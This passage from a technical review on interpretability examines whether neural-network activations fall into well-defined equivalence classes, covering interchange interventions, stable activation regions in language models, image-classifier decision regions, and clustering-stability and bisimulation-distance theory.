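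This limits the averages over large parts of a class but not the effect of any single member. In the earlier class of 1,000 activations with ten exceptions, suppose the effect is the probability of one outcome, which is 1 for the exceptions and 0 for the rest. With ε = 0.1, a part must contain more than 100 activations to count, so its average is at most 10/101, or about 0.099. The average for the whole class is 0.01. These averages differ by less than ε, so the class passes, although an exception and any other member differ by 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

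The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique partition, and when there are many outcomes, many partitions can satisfy it. Suppose ε = 0.1 and every outcome class contains at least 100 outcomes. Any part that counts then has more than ten outcomes, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average is below 0.1. Any two of these averages therefore differ by less than 0.1, and every partition of the causes passes, including a random one and the one that puts all the causes in a single class. A language model's vocabulary is easily large enough for this.

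The proof also has gaps. Huang, Lu and Tolbert treat the causes and outcomes as points in a network, link each cause x to each outcome y with weight P(y | x), and apply a lemma by Csaba and Pluhár about weighted networks. For ℓ classes, the lemma allows up to εℓ² irregular pairs of classes (40 pairs when ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 20), but the theorem allows none.

More seriously, the lemma assumes that the average weight between any two large, separate sets of points is within a fixed factor of the average for the whole network. The network in the proof only has links between causes and outcomes, so the average weight between two large sets of causes, or two large sets of outcomes, is zero, which violates the assumption. The gap may be repairable, because Szemerédi's original lemma for unweighted networks doesn't need this assumption. The lemma also covers only finite networks, so applying it to a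 continuous activation space would first require sampling the space or dividing it into cells.

Even a corrected theorem would only show that a suitable partition exists. The k-means method that Huang, Lu and Tolbert used on their own data doesn't search for regular partitions.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers who study neural networks usually measure approximate abstraction with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses them to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. In one task, the network receives two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

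Take the base input (A, A, B, B), for which the answer is "true", and the source input (C, D, E, E), whose left pair doesn't match. If we replace the algorithm's result for the left pair with the one from the source input, the left pair counts as different and the right pair as the same, so the answer becomes "false". The experimenter makes the same replacement in the network by patching in the part of the source activation that is supposed to represent the left pair, then checks whether the network also outputs "false". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

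Geiger, Wu and colleagues find the relevant part of the activation by training a rotation of the activation space, so that the part can be a set of directions instead of a set of neurons. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, this method reached an accuracy of 1.00 at the first layer, where guessing would give about 0.50. A search through groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-based choice closest to the learned directions reached 0.73.

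The accuracy of 1.00 is strong evidence that the algorithm describes the first layer, but it is the best of three runs and was measured on the data used to train the rotation. A flexible enough search can also find directions that work by accident. On untrained networks with random weights, the same method did no better than chance when the layers were small, but its accuracy rose when the layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

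Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 minus the average error, where a matching answer counts as an error of 0 and a different answer as an error of 1. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain how this measure fits into the general theory of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, in which a researcher chooses a way to score the similarity of two results, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic to combine the scores. Interchange-intervention accuracy scores only exact agreement and takes the plain average. Like an effect defined by the top token, it does not measure how much probability the network assigns to its answer.

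### Where the errors are

We can't tell from an accuracy below 100% whether the errors are spread over the whole class or concentrated near its edge. Suppose the activations at some layer are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, and a researcher proposes that the network answers "yes" when the patched activation is above 0. If the network switches at 0.2 instead, the tenth of patches between 0 and 0.2 all give the wrong answer, so the accuracy is 90%. The accuracy is also 90% if the network switches at 0 but gives the wrong answer for one patch in ten all along the line.

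If the boundary is misplaced, moving it to 0.2 removes every error, and the original classes were already reliable outside a narrow band. If the errors are scattered, no boundary removes them and no part of either class is reliable. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to record which patches fail and compare their positions with the boundary.

Errors can also be concentrated in certain inputs. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an accuracy of 70% means an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading. Suppose the algorithm works for every replacement among 84% of the inputs and fails whenever any other input is involved. Since 0.84² is about 0.71, the accuracy would be close to 70%. It would also be 70% if the algorithm failed in 30% of the replacements involving each input. In a task with two equally likely answers, an algorithm that describes only 40% of the replacements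 would still score 70% if the network answered randomly in the rest, because half of those answers would match by chance.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues respond by allowing the network's algorithm to differ between inputs. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and tested several accounts of what each layer represents. Up to layer 4, they could find the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. In between, accounts such as "the network has added the first two numbers but not the third" were only partly accurate.

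Their method combines such accounts as follows.

1. For each algorithm and each pair of inputs, try the replacement in both directions and record how often the network agrees with the algorithm.
2. For each algorithm, start with the inputs that have the best record and keep adding inputs for as long as the accuracy within the group stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.

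Pîslar and colleagues assign any leftover inputs to a trivial model that leaves the steps between input and output unspecified. This model is always accurate but explains nothing, so they measure an explanation's strength by the share of inputs that don't need the trivial model.

They also applied the method to a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as working out the truth value of "not (not X and Y)". At a threshold of 100%, individual algorithms covered about half the inputs or fewer. One combination of two algorithms covered 75%, and another covered 88%. At a threshold of 80%, each algorithm covered all the inputs on its own, so combining them added nothing.

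The combinations show that some of the apparent inaccuracy came from applying one algorithm to inputs that fit another. But the groups depend on the threshold and on a procedure that assigns the largest group first, much as a partition of activations depends on ε and the clustering algorithm. The procedure also scores only replacements between inputs in the same group, so 100% accuracy within each group is not evidence about the effect of moving an activation from one group to another. It forms the groups from the test results, so it identifies which inputs fit each algorithm but doesn't explain why the network would treat them differently.

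## Whether activations in trained networks fall into separate groups

The failure of transitivity matters much less in practice if the effects of the activations that real inputs produce fall into narrow groups separated by gaps wider than the tolerance. Most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers write a series of slightly different activations into a network and measure how quickly the output changes. In trained language models, they find stable regions where the output changes little, with sharp changes at the boundaries. Some papers call these regions plateaus or basins.

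### Barriers between pairs of activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, which studies Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They took two activations from ordinary text, scaled them to the same length, and drew a circle through both, centred on the origin of activation space. They then ran points on the circle through several middle layers and measured the speed, which is how far the resulting activation moves for each small turn along the circle. The effect here is the activation a few layers later, not the model's final output. The speed was low around each of the two original activations and peaked between them, forming what they call a velocity barrier.

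Barriers do not appear between just any two points. Finlayson and colleagues also made synthetic activations, some drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Two synthetic activations usually shared a single region. The researchers then tested how well barrier height distinguishes 128 real pairs from synthetic ones. The probability that a real pair has a higher barrier than a synthetic pair was between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

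These scores also limit how often two real activations can share a region. A pair in the same region has no barrier between them, so it can at best tie with a synthetic pair, and a tie counts as half. If a fraction f of the real pairs shared a region, the score could not exceed 1 − f/2. Llama's higher score was 0.980, so at most 4% of its real pairs shared a region. OLMo's was 0.996, which gives at most 0.8%. With k regions, two random activations share one at least 1/k of the time, so the scores suggest at least 25 regions in Llama and 125 in OLMo. The true numbers could be far larger, and the regions would be useless as classes if every token in every context had its own.

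The same researchers found larger regions when they looked in particular directions. They averaged Llama's activations on English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles, and used the differences between the averages to define a two-dimensional slice through an activation. Each slice contained three regions, one per language, and the activation lay in the region of its own language. In the barrier test, most of the random pairs were probably two English activations, yet barriers separated nearly all the pairs. Two English activations can therefore count as in the same region or in different ones, depending on the path between them.

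The language regions affect what the model writes. Adding the English-to-Chinese difference to an activation often makes Llama continue in Chinese, but a fixed amount can fall short of the Chinese region or overshoot it. Finlayson and colleagues instead chose the amount separately for each activation, so that the activation landed at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring region. On 10,000 tokens of web text, this reduced the share of non-Chinese outputs from 8.2% with the best fixed amount to 6.6%, and raised the share of Chinese outputs from 74.8% to 77.9%. The gain is modest, but the method uses only the speeds, not the output.

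### Interpolating between two prompts

Janiak and colleagues had used a simpler experiment two years earlier.

1. Run prompts A and B, and save the last token's activation after the first layer of each.
2. Patch 50 activations into prompt A, one at a time, evenly spaced along the straight line from A's activation to B's.
3. For each one, measure how far the final-layer activation is from its value in the unpatched run of A, and divide by the distance when B's activation is in place.

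If the output changes at a constant rate, this relative distance rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. In Qwen2-0.5B, the rise was roughly straight for similar prompts, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the distance stayed low, jumped, and then stayed high. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions jumped in much the same way.

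The jumps support coarse classes. When the output stays close to A's for the first part of the line and close to B's for the last part, many different thresholds put the boundary in nearly the same place. Finer classes are hard to justify from the straight lines, because no point between "mist" and "dust" stands out as the boundary.

The relative distance alone doesn't support Janiak and colleagues' reading of a straight line as a sign that both activations are in the same region, because it is divided by the total change and so doesn't show how large that change is. If the total change is below ε, all the activations on the line have nearly the same effect, but if it is many times ε, the line is a chain between two activations with clearly different effects.

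To see how general the jumps are, they repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in larger models. It was nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper during training. Two-dimensional slices of OLMo-7B's activation space showed smooth gradients before training and distinct regions afterwards. In a few slices, one region seemed to split in two as training went on.

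But larger models may not have clearer classes. In the larger Qwen2 models, the results for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less than in the smallest one. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, a few large regions could split into many small ones as models grow, and "mist" and "dust" might end up in different regions.

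The jumps may also have less to do with meaning than the hand-picked examples suggest. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs with a slope above 10 had different last tokens. Many of the low-slope pairs had nothing else in common, such as two unrelated fragments that both ended in "the" and two others that ended in a comma. After only one layer, the last token's activation probably still mainly reflects which token it is. Tokens are separate items before the network processes them, so gaps between their activations need not reflect classes the network has learned. Patching after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead gave smoother curves, but they still jumped near the middle. The barriers in Llama's middle layers are also hard to explain by the early layers alone.

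Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but say, without giving details, that Gemma was a notable exception. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) does report stable regions in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. Its experiments rotated activations instead of moving them along a straight line, so the exception Janiak and colleagues saw may have come from their method or from the particular Gemma model they used.

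Even the steepest of these changes is continuous, so a chain of approximately equivalent activations can still cross it in the full activation space. At most, a sharp boundary makes gaps more likely among the activations that real inputs produce.

### How the layers sharpen a jump

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the jumps through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the flat stretches a little flatter and the jump a little steeper, so the sharpness depended mainly on how many layers lay between the patch and the measurement. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. When they held the attention blocks' outputs fixed, the curves changed little, but holding the MLP blocks' outputs fixed removed the flat stretches completely. Some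 pairs of prompts gave fairly straight curves even in the unmodified network.

Small changes at each layer can build up. For example, let t be the position between two prompts, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³. This keeps 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and moves every other point towards the nearer end. A point at 0.30 moves to 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04. The slope at the middle is 1.5 after one layer and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, after ten. By then, 97.7% of starting positions end up within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

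The effects then seem to come from two groups, even if the activations were spread evenly. Suppose 100 activations are evenly spaced from 0.005 to 0.995, and ε = 0.10. Their effects form one group of 49 near 0 and another of 49 near 1, with two isolated values between them at about 0.24 and 0.76. The relation is transitive on this sample. With 1,000 evenly spaced activations, neighbouring effects never differ by more than 0.058, so a chain connects all of them and the relation is no longer transitive.

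The two groups are still a good summary in this example, since only about 23 of the 1,000 activations have effects between 0.05 and 0.95. A method that tolerates a few exceptions would easily find the groups, but single linkage would not.

The example also shows that whether the activations fall into groups depends on where the researcher measures their effects. After one layer, the effects of the same 1,000 activations are spread over the whole range. A researcher who measures at a later layer, or at the final output, is more likely to find groups.

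### How flat the regions are

Work on stable regions began with the smallest GPT-2 model. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's activation in random directions near the start of the network and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. Around real activations, the divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Around random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, it rose immediately. Heimersheim and Mendel point out that the difference may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely when its activations are unlike any it normally computes.

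KL divergence makes a region look flatter than it is, because it behaves like a squared distance for small changes. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a step-shaped KL curve even for perturbations after the last layer, where no later layers could resist the change. This effect can't explain the difference between real and random starting points, since Heimersheim and Mendel used the same measure for both, but it makes the 40° figure hard to interpret.

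Giglemiani and colleagues measured changes in output by the straight-line distance between final-layer activations. They moved 1,000 real activations towards other real ones in 100 equal steps. The output changed fastest at step 52 on average, with a standard deviation of 7, and the jumps were concentrated between steps 30 and 70. Before the jump, the distance rose in a roughly straight line, with a slope that varied from case to case. Two activations on the same side of a jump can therefore still produce outputs that differ by more than ε, and a small enough ε would divide a stable region in the same way as any other continuous range.

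The edge of a region also depends on a threshold. Giglemiani and colleagues set the edge where the final-layer distance passes 20, while Heimersheim and Mendel used a KL divergence of 0.5 in some of their tests. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but the model's sensitivity varied too much between directions, by a factor of up to about 70 when measured by KL divergence. Some directions never reached the threshold, and others crossed it almost at once. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then gave each pair of directions its own threshold, set at half the largest change that the less responsive direction could produce. A fixed ε can therefore miss the boundary in some directions and place it too early, inside the flat part, in others.

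Some evidence suggests that the boundaries are related to concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and compared single directions with mixtures of two. If the model responded only to the overall size of a change, after allowing for how sensitive it is to each direction, the boundary between two directions would be an ellipse. They measured the boundary's shape with an exponent that is 2 for an ellipse and higher when the boundary bulges outwards between the two directions. The average was 2.42 for the concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. The results were similar in all six models and when they halved or doubled the threshold.

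The bulge is small. With an exponent of 2.4, a step along an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 6% longer than a step along either alone. This means the model is slightly more sensitive to a pure change in gender or wealth than to a blend of the two. It doesn't mean that the model represents people's wealth in separate levels.

The evidence that the model is especially sensitive to the differences between real activations has weakened. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that moving an activation x towards another real activation y changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random point. Lee and Heimersheim noticed that moving from x towards y also removes part of x. They repeated the comparison in the sixth layer on about 2 million tokens, using differences between two activations other than x. Real and random differences then had nearly the same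 effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report saying that he is less confident in that result.

### Paths between images

Researchers can examine chains more directly in image classifiers, because each step is an image they can look at. These chains consist of inputs instead of activations, and the effect is the predicted label or the confidence in it.

If the effect is the label alone, all images with the same label are exactly equivalent, and we can ask whether they form one connected region. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, describe earlier work by Fawzi and colleagues, who often found nearly straight paths between images with the same label that stayed inside the region. To test for holes, Swaminathan and Akgün joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill it with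 a surface of images that all had that label. They filled all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers, checking the labels at closely spaced points. They also filled all 2,000 loops in networks trained on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained networks, which were adjusted to keep them from giving nearly every image the same label.

So the region for "goose" seems to be one connected piece rather than separate pieces for different kinds of goose picture. Counting each connected piece as its own class would then give the same classes as effect equivalence, so the region's shape offers no natural way to divide it further.

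Two images can be in the same region even if there is a barrier, a rise in the classifier's loss, on the straight path between them. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) blended pairs of ImageNet photographs from the same class and measured the loss, which rises as the classifier's confidence in that class falls. For the median pair out of 5,000, the loss at the worst blend was 0.47 higher than for the photograph classified less confidently, so the confidence fell to about 63% of that photograph's value. But the barrier was easy to avoid. In one example, they added a faint pattern, no stronger than 5% of the brightest pixel, to the worst blend and routed the path through the adjusted image. The confidence then stayed above 99.9% along the whole path.

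The same could be true of the velocity barriers in language models. Finlayson and colleagues measured speed along a circle, and a slightly different route might have a lower barrier or none. If the two activations have different effects, the total change is the same along every route, but it might be gradual.

Paths of nearly constant confidence can also lead to images that look completely different. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) start from a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and move towards a photograph of another, such as a Scottish terrier. Their algorithm repeats three steps.

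1. Find the direction in which the loss for "goose" changes fastest.
2. Move towards the terrier, leaving out any movement in that direction.
3. Make a small correction that raises the confidence in "goose", and stop if the confidence has fallen too far.

The result looks like the terrier to a person, but the network still classifies it as a goose. The experiment used about 1,000 photographs, with five targets for each. With a standard ResNet-50 classifier, the final images differed from their targets by about 0.8% of the pixel range. The average confidence in the original class was 0.99 for the starting photographs and 0.96 along straight lines from them to the final images.

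The images on the path from the goose to the false terrier form a chain, and all have nearly the same effect. Replacing the false terrier with the real photograph changes the picture very little but changes the output a great deal. Because the network is continuous, a chain crosses that short distance too, through images that produce every intermediate level of confidence. A chain therefore joins the two photographs, but most of its steps involve images that no camera would produce. Whether a chain could connect them using photographs alone depends on how photographs are distributed, and the same is true of activations.

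### Where real activations lie

Flat surroundings are compatible with a continuous range of effects. Suppose that real activations all have v = 0 but can have any u, and that the network's output changes with u but not with small changes in v. The surroundings of every real activation are then flat along v, but the effects of real activations vary continuously with u. With hundreds of dimensions like v, a random perturbation would hardly change u. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its length along any given direction. Experiments with random perturbations therefore can't distinguish this case from one with separate groups.

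Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention a similar possibility, that real activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the network corrects small movements away from it. Finlayson and colleagues expect something like this for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts. If so, separate regions for different words or languages could each contain a continuous range of effects.

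*From Directions to Regions* (2026) examines the positions of real activations rather than the effects of artificial ones. It describes the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as a mixture of Gaussian regions. Narrow regions cover a few specific tokens or contexts, while broad ones cover a theme. Gemma's regions mostly grouped activations by token type, and Llama's mostly by meaning.

These regions are not evidence of gaps. The researchers choose how many regions to fit, and fitting more of them produced more narrow ones in both models. Gaussian regions have no edges and can overlap, and the researchers treat some collections of them as pieces of a single curved surface. The regions also group activations by position, which can be a poor predictor of their effects.

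Real activations do occupy unusual places, though. Finlayson and colleagues found that the middle layers tend to lengthen real activations but often shorten synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance. At the best layer of each model, ranking activations by this change in length alone placed a real one above a synthetic one at least 96% of the time. The real activations in their slices also lay inside stable regions, not on the boundaries, as one would expect if there were gaps.

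But the published language slices show only six activations, two for each language. If 2.3% of activations lay near a boundary, as in the ten-layer example, six random activations would include none of them 87% of the time. Text that switches between English and Chinese mid-sentence might produce activations near a boundary more often than Wikipedia articles do. A direct test, which the experiments described here don't include, would patch many thousands of recorded activations, some from unusual texts like these, into the same place in the same prompt and check whether any gap in the effects remains wider than ε as the sample grows.

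## Macro-variables that do not depend on an arbitrary cut

If the effects of activations fell into groups with wide gaps between them, most thresholds and algorithms would give the same classes. Where the gaps are narrow or missing, a researcher can still describe a network coarsely without choosing a single threshold, for example by keeping every threshold or by doing without classes. Each alternative is stable under some changes but has a drawback.

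### Classes that persist over a range of thresholds

The most cautious approach is to accept a class only if a gap separates it from everything outside it, and to report the thresholds ε at which the class exists. Let D be the largest effect distance between two members of the class, and g the smallest effect distance between a member and a non-member. When D ≤ ε < g, all members have nearly the same effect, and no member has nearly the same effect as a non-member. The class then meets both requirements, which partitions usually violate.

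If five activations have effects 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, 0.50 and 0.53, the first three form a class with D = 0.04 and g = 0.46, which exists at every tolerance from 0.04 up to, but not including, 0.46. The other two form a class from 0.03 up to the same limit. Among the five activations a to e, with effects 0.00, 0.08, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.33, the only such class with two to four members is {b, c}, which exists only from 0.07 to just below 0.08.

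Kuroda and colleagues measure how well separated a class is with the ratio D/g, which doesn't depend on the units. The ratio is about 0.09 for the group of three and 0.88 for {b, c}.

These ranges also show how much measurement error a class can withstand. If each effect is wrong by at most η, each distance is wrong by at most 2η, so D can rise and g can fall by up to 2η. With η = 0.05, the group of three still exists at least from 0.14 to 0.36, and it survives any error below 0.105. An error of 0.0025 in each effect is enough to destroy {b, c}.

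New data can narrow the range more. One new activation with an effect of 0.27 would reduce g from 0.46 to 0.23 for both groups. Eleven new activations spread evenly across the gap would reduce g to about 0.038, and the group of three would no longer qualify at any tolerance. A reported range is therefore hard to interpret without the number of activations used and the kinds of prompts that produced them.

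Vaz, de Mello and Grossi (2019), in *Coarse-Refinement Dilemma*, recommend tracking the classes as both the threshold and the amount of data change. They argue that very fine partitions are unstable when new data arrive, while very coarse ones fail to represent the data. Choosing the partition that lasts over the longest range of thresholds would favour the coarsest one, because in the first example the class containing all five activations exists at every tolerance from 0.53 upwards.

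This approach often returns no useful classes. If the effects fill a continuous interval, every gap shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The researcher still has to judge how wide a range is enough, although readers who know the range can judge for themselves.

### Every threshold at once

A researcher can also keep the classes for all thresholds together. For any two activations x and y, look at every chain of activations between them, note the largest step in each chain, and take the smallest of these numbers:

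u(x, y) = min over all chains from x to y of the largest effect distance in the chain.

Going directly from a to e takes a step of 0.33, but the chain through b, c and d has no step larger than 0.09, so u(a, e) = 0.09. The values for all five activations are:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| b | 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| c | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
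| d | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| e | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Joining a chain from x to y to a chain from y to z gives a chain from x to z whose largest step is the larger of the two. It follows that

u(x, z) ≤ max(u(x, y), u(y, z)).

A distance with this property is an ultrametric. Under the ordinary triangle inequality, two steps of length ε can span a distance of up to 2ε, but in an ultrametric they span at most ε. The relation "u is at most ε" is therefore transitive for every ε, and its classes are the single-linkage clusters at that threshold. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, prove that an ultrametric on a finite set carries the same information as a dendrogram, a tree of nested partitions that records the threshold of each merge.

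They also prove that this tree is stable. If no effect distance changes by more than η, neither does any value of u. Each step in the chain that gave the old value of u(x, y) grows by at most η, so the new value is at most η larger. The same argument in reverse shows that it is at most η smaller.

Suppose a second measurement puts the effect of c at 0.17 instead of 0.15. Complete linkage then returns three entirely different classes at ε = 0.10. In the table above, u(b, c) rises from 0.07 to 0.09, u(c, d) falls from 0.09 to 0.07, u(a, c) rises from 0.08 to 0.09, and the rest stay the same. Carlsson and Mémoli show the instability of complete linkage with three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2. Complete linkage merges all three at a threshold of 1, because the two smallest distances are tied. Moving the last point outwards by any amount breaks the tie and delays its merge until the threshold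 exceeds 2.

This guarantee covers the tree but not the partition at a chosen threshold. At ε = 0.08, the first measurement gives {a, b, c}, {d} and {e}, while the second gives {a, b}, {c, d} and {e}. Reporting only one level of the tree reintroduces the arbitrary cut.

A more general version of the theorem covers samples of different sizes. It compares two sets of points by matching them as closely as possible and taking the largest remaining difference between corresponding distances. By this measure, two single-linkage trees never differ more than the data they came from. As a sample grows to cover an underlying set made of separate connected pieces, its tree converges to a tree of the pieces. If the effects of real activations filled two intervals 0.40 apart, the tree would converge to two branches that merge at 0.40. If they filled one interval, every merge threshold would approach zero.

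The same thing happens in the full activation space when F is continuous. Chains of arbitrarily small steps connect all activations, so u is zero for every pair, and the tree is stable but contains no information.

Single linkage is stable because it does not account for how wide a class is, so it gives the same tree for the line and the ring described earlier. Carlsson and Mémoli acknowledge this weakness and note that it is why practitioners usually prefer average or complete linkage.

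One remedy is to stop two classes from merging when only a thin chain connects them. *Gromov-Hausdorff stability of linkage-based hierarchical clustering methods* (Martínez-Pérez, 2013) proves that, apart from unusual cases, any such rule makes the clustering method unstable, because it can merge the classes in one set of points and keep them apart in another that is arbitrarily similar. The standard linkage methods have a weaker guarantee of stability, which applies when the original distances are close to an ultrametric, roughly when the data already consist of nested, well-separated groups.

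Kullback–Leibler divergence needs separate treatment because it depends on direction and violates the triangle inequality. Carlsson, Mémoli and colleagues (2013) show in *Axiomatic Construction of Hierarchical Clustering in Asymmetric Networks* that hierarchical clustering doesn't require the triangle inequality. They describe two stable ways to build a tree from a directed measure. In reciprocal clustering, each step counts as the larger of its values in the two directions. In nonreciprocal clustering, the chain from x to y and the chain back may pass through different activations. They prove that any method meeting two simple conditions merges each pair at a threshold between the thresholds from these two methods. If the two trees agree, every method that meets the conditions gives the same tree.

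Keeping the whole tree also avoids Kleinberg's impossibility theorem, which applies to methods that return one partition. Kuroda and colleagues adapt the theorem's three conditions to trees. Richness requires only that every partition can appear somewhere in a tree, and consistency lets new, finer classes appear as long as the original partition stays in the tree.

This last allowance removes the conflict. In the earlier example where the five activations moved into two tight groups, a tree can contain both groups and the class of all five.

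Single linkage satisfies the three conditions if it carries out tied merges together, but complete and average linkage do not. Kuroda and colleagues construct infinitely many other methods that satisfy them, and some of these produce classes that can't fit into one tree. Each method has a limit on D/g, which can depend on the size of the class, and the tree includes every class below that limit. Any finite list of methods has a common limit, but no limit works for all methods. So even with the whole tree, only classes with wide enough gaps around them don't depend on the method.

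### Distances instead of classes

An analysis can also report only how far apart activations' effects are, without sorting the activations as a tree does. When d is a metric, the effect distance d(F(x), F(y)) is a pseudometric on activations. It has all the properties of a metric except that two different activations can be at distance 0, which happens exactly when they are effect-equivalent. The effect distance measures how close two activations are to being effect-equivalent without needing a threshold, and an error of η in each effect changes this distance by at most 2η.

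For a system that runs in steps, the researcher has to decide how differences at later steps count towards the distance. A behavioural pseudometric does this for the states of a Markov chain, and gives a distance of 0 exactly when two states are bisimilar. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, study a common version. If r(x) is a number that labels state x, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the distance U satisfies

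U(x, y) = (1 − γ)|r(x) − r(y)| + γ min Σ p(x′, y′) U(x′, y′).

The first term is the current visible difference between x and y. The second is the expected distance between their next states, minimized over all pairings p of those states that preserve each side's probabilities.

For example, suppose a working communication channel breaks for good with probability p at each step, and compare it with a perfect channel that never breaks. A working channel has label 1 and a broken one has label 0.

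1. While both channels work, their labels are the same, so the first term is 0.
2. After one step, with probability p, the imperfect channel is broken. A broken channel and a perfect one differ forever, so their distance is 1.
3. Otherwise both still work, and their distance is U again. This gives U = γ(p + (1 − p)U), so U = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.001, the distance is about 0.009 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.50 when γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, so that later steps count as much as early ones, the distance approaches 1.

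Kiefer and Tang warn that, without discounting, a tiny change in the probabilities can move the distance between two states from 0 to 1. Two perfect channels are at distance 0, but if one of them has any chance of breaking, the distance is 1. This is accurate about the long run, since the imperfect channel will almost certainly break eventually. But a channel that breaks once in a thousand steps is then as far from a perfect channel as one that breaks half the time.

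Two imperfect channels can also be far apart even when their break probabilities are close. If they break with probabilities p < q, the undiscounted distance U satisfies U = (q − p) + (1 − q)U, so U = 1 − p/q. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.002, the distance is 0.5. *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (Desharnais, 2025) gives the smaller value q − p for this case, which counts only the difference at the first step.

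The ε-distance, which Desharnais defends as an alternative, doesn't have this problem. It is the smallest ε for which two states are ε-bisimilar, or the limit of such values if there is no smallest one. The imperfect channel is at ε-distance p from the perfect one, and two imperfect channels are at ε-distance q − p, so a small change in the probabilities produces a small change in the distance. The ε-distance satisfies the triangle inequality because ε₁-bisimilarity followed by ε₂-bisimilarity gives (ε₁ + ε₂)-bisimilarity. Desharnais points out that the relations for different values of ε together form a uniformity, a structure that describes closeness without classes. In a uniformity, two steps within ε/2 stay within ε, which is a weaker property than transitivity.

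A small ε-distance does not rule out large differences in the long run, because small differences at each step can add up. Researchers comparing two patches in a language model should therefore choose the distance based on whether they care about the next token or a long continuation. Computing time also matters. Kiefer and Tang report that the original algorithm for ε-bisimulation takes time proportional to the seventh power of the number of states, so ten times as many states can take ten million times as long.

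Pairwise distances alone are also a poor summary. A sample of 10,000 activations has almost 50 million pairs, and a table of that many distances does not explain what the network is doing.

### Continuous macro-variables

A few continuous numbers can often replace such a table. In the network F(u, v) = u + v, the macro-variable s = u + v takes every real value, and the effect distance between two activations is the difference between their values of s. This description requires no cut. For example, a researcher can see from the values s = 4.999 and s = 5.001 that the two activations' effects are 0.002 apart.

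A continuous macro-variable also remains accurate when there is a faint second output δu, even though the exact classes shrink from lines to points as soon as δ is nonzero. The sum s still predicts the first output perfectly, and predicting 0 for the second output gives an error of only δ|u|. If u stays between −10 and 10 and δ = 0.000001, the error is at most 0.00001. This error grows gradually from zero as δ moves away from 0.

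Small changes to the network have a similarly small effect. If further training turns F into u + 1.01v, the old s is wrong by 0.01|v|, which is at most 0.1 when v is between −10 and 10. Intervening on s is also nearly unambiguous. With the faint output, two activations with s = 5 differ in effect by at most 0.00002 when u is between −10 and 10.

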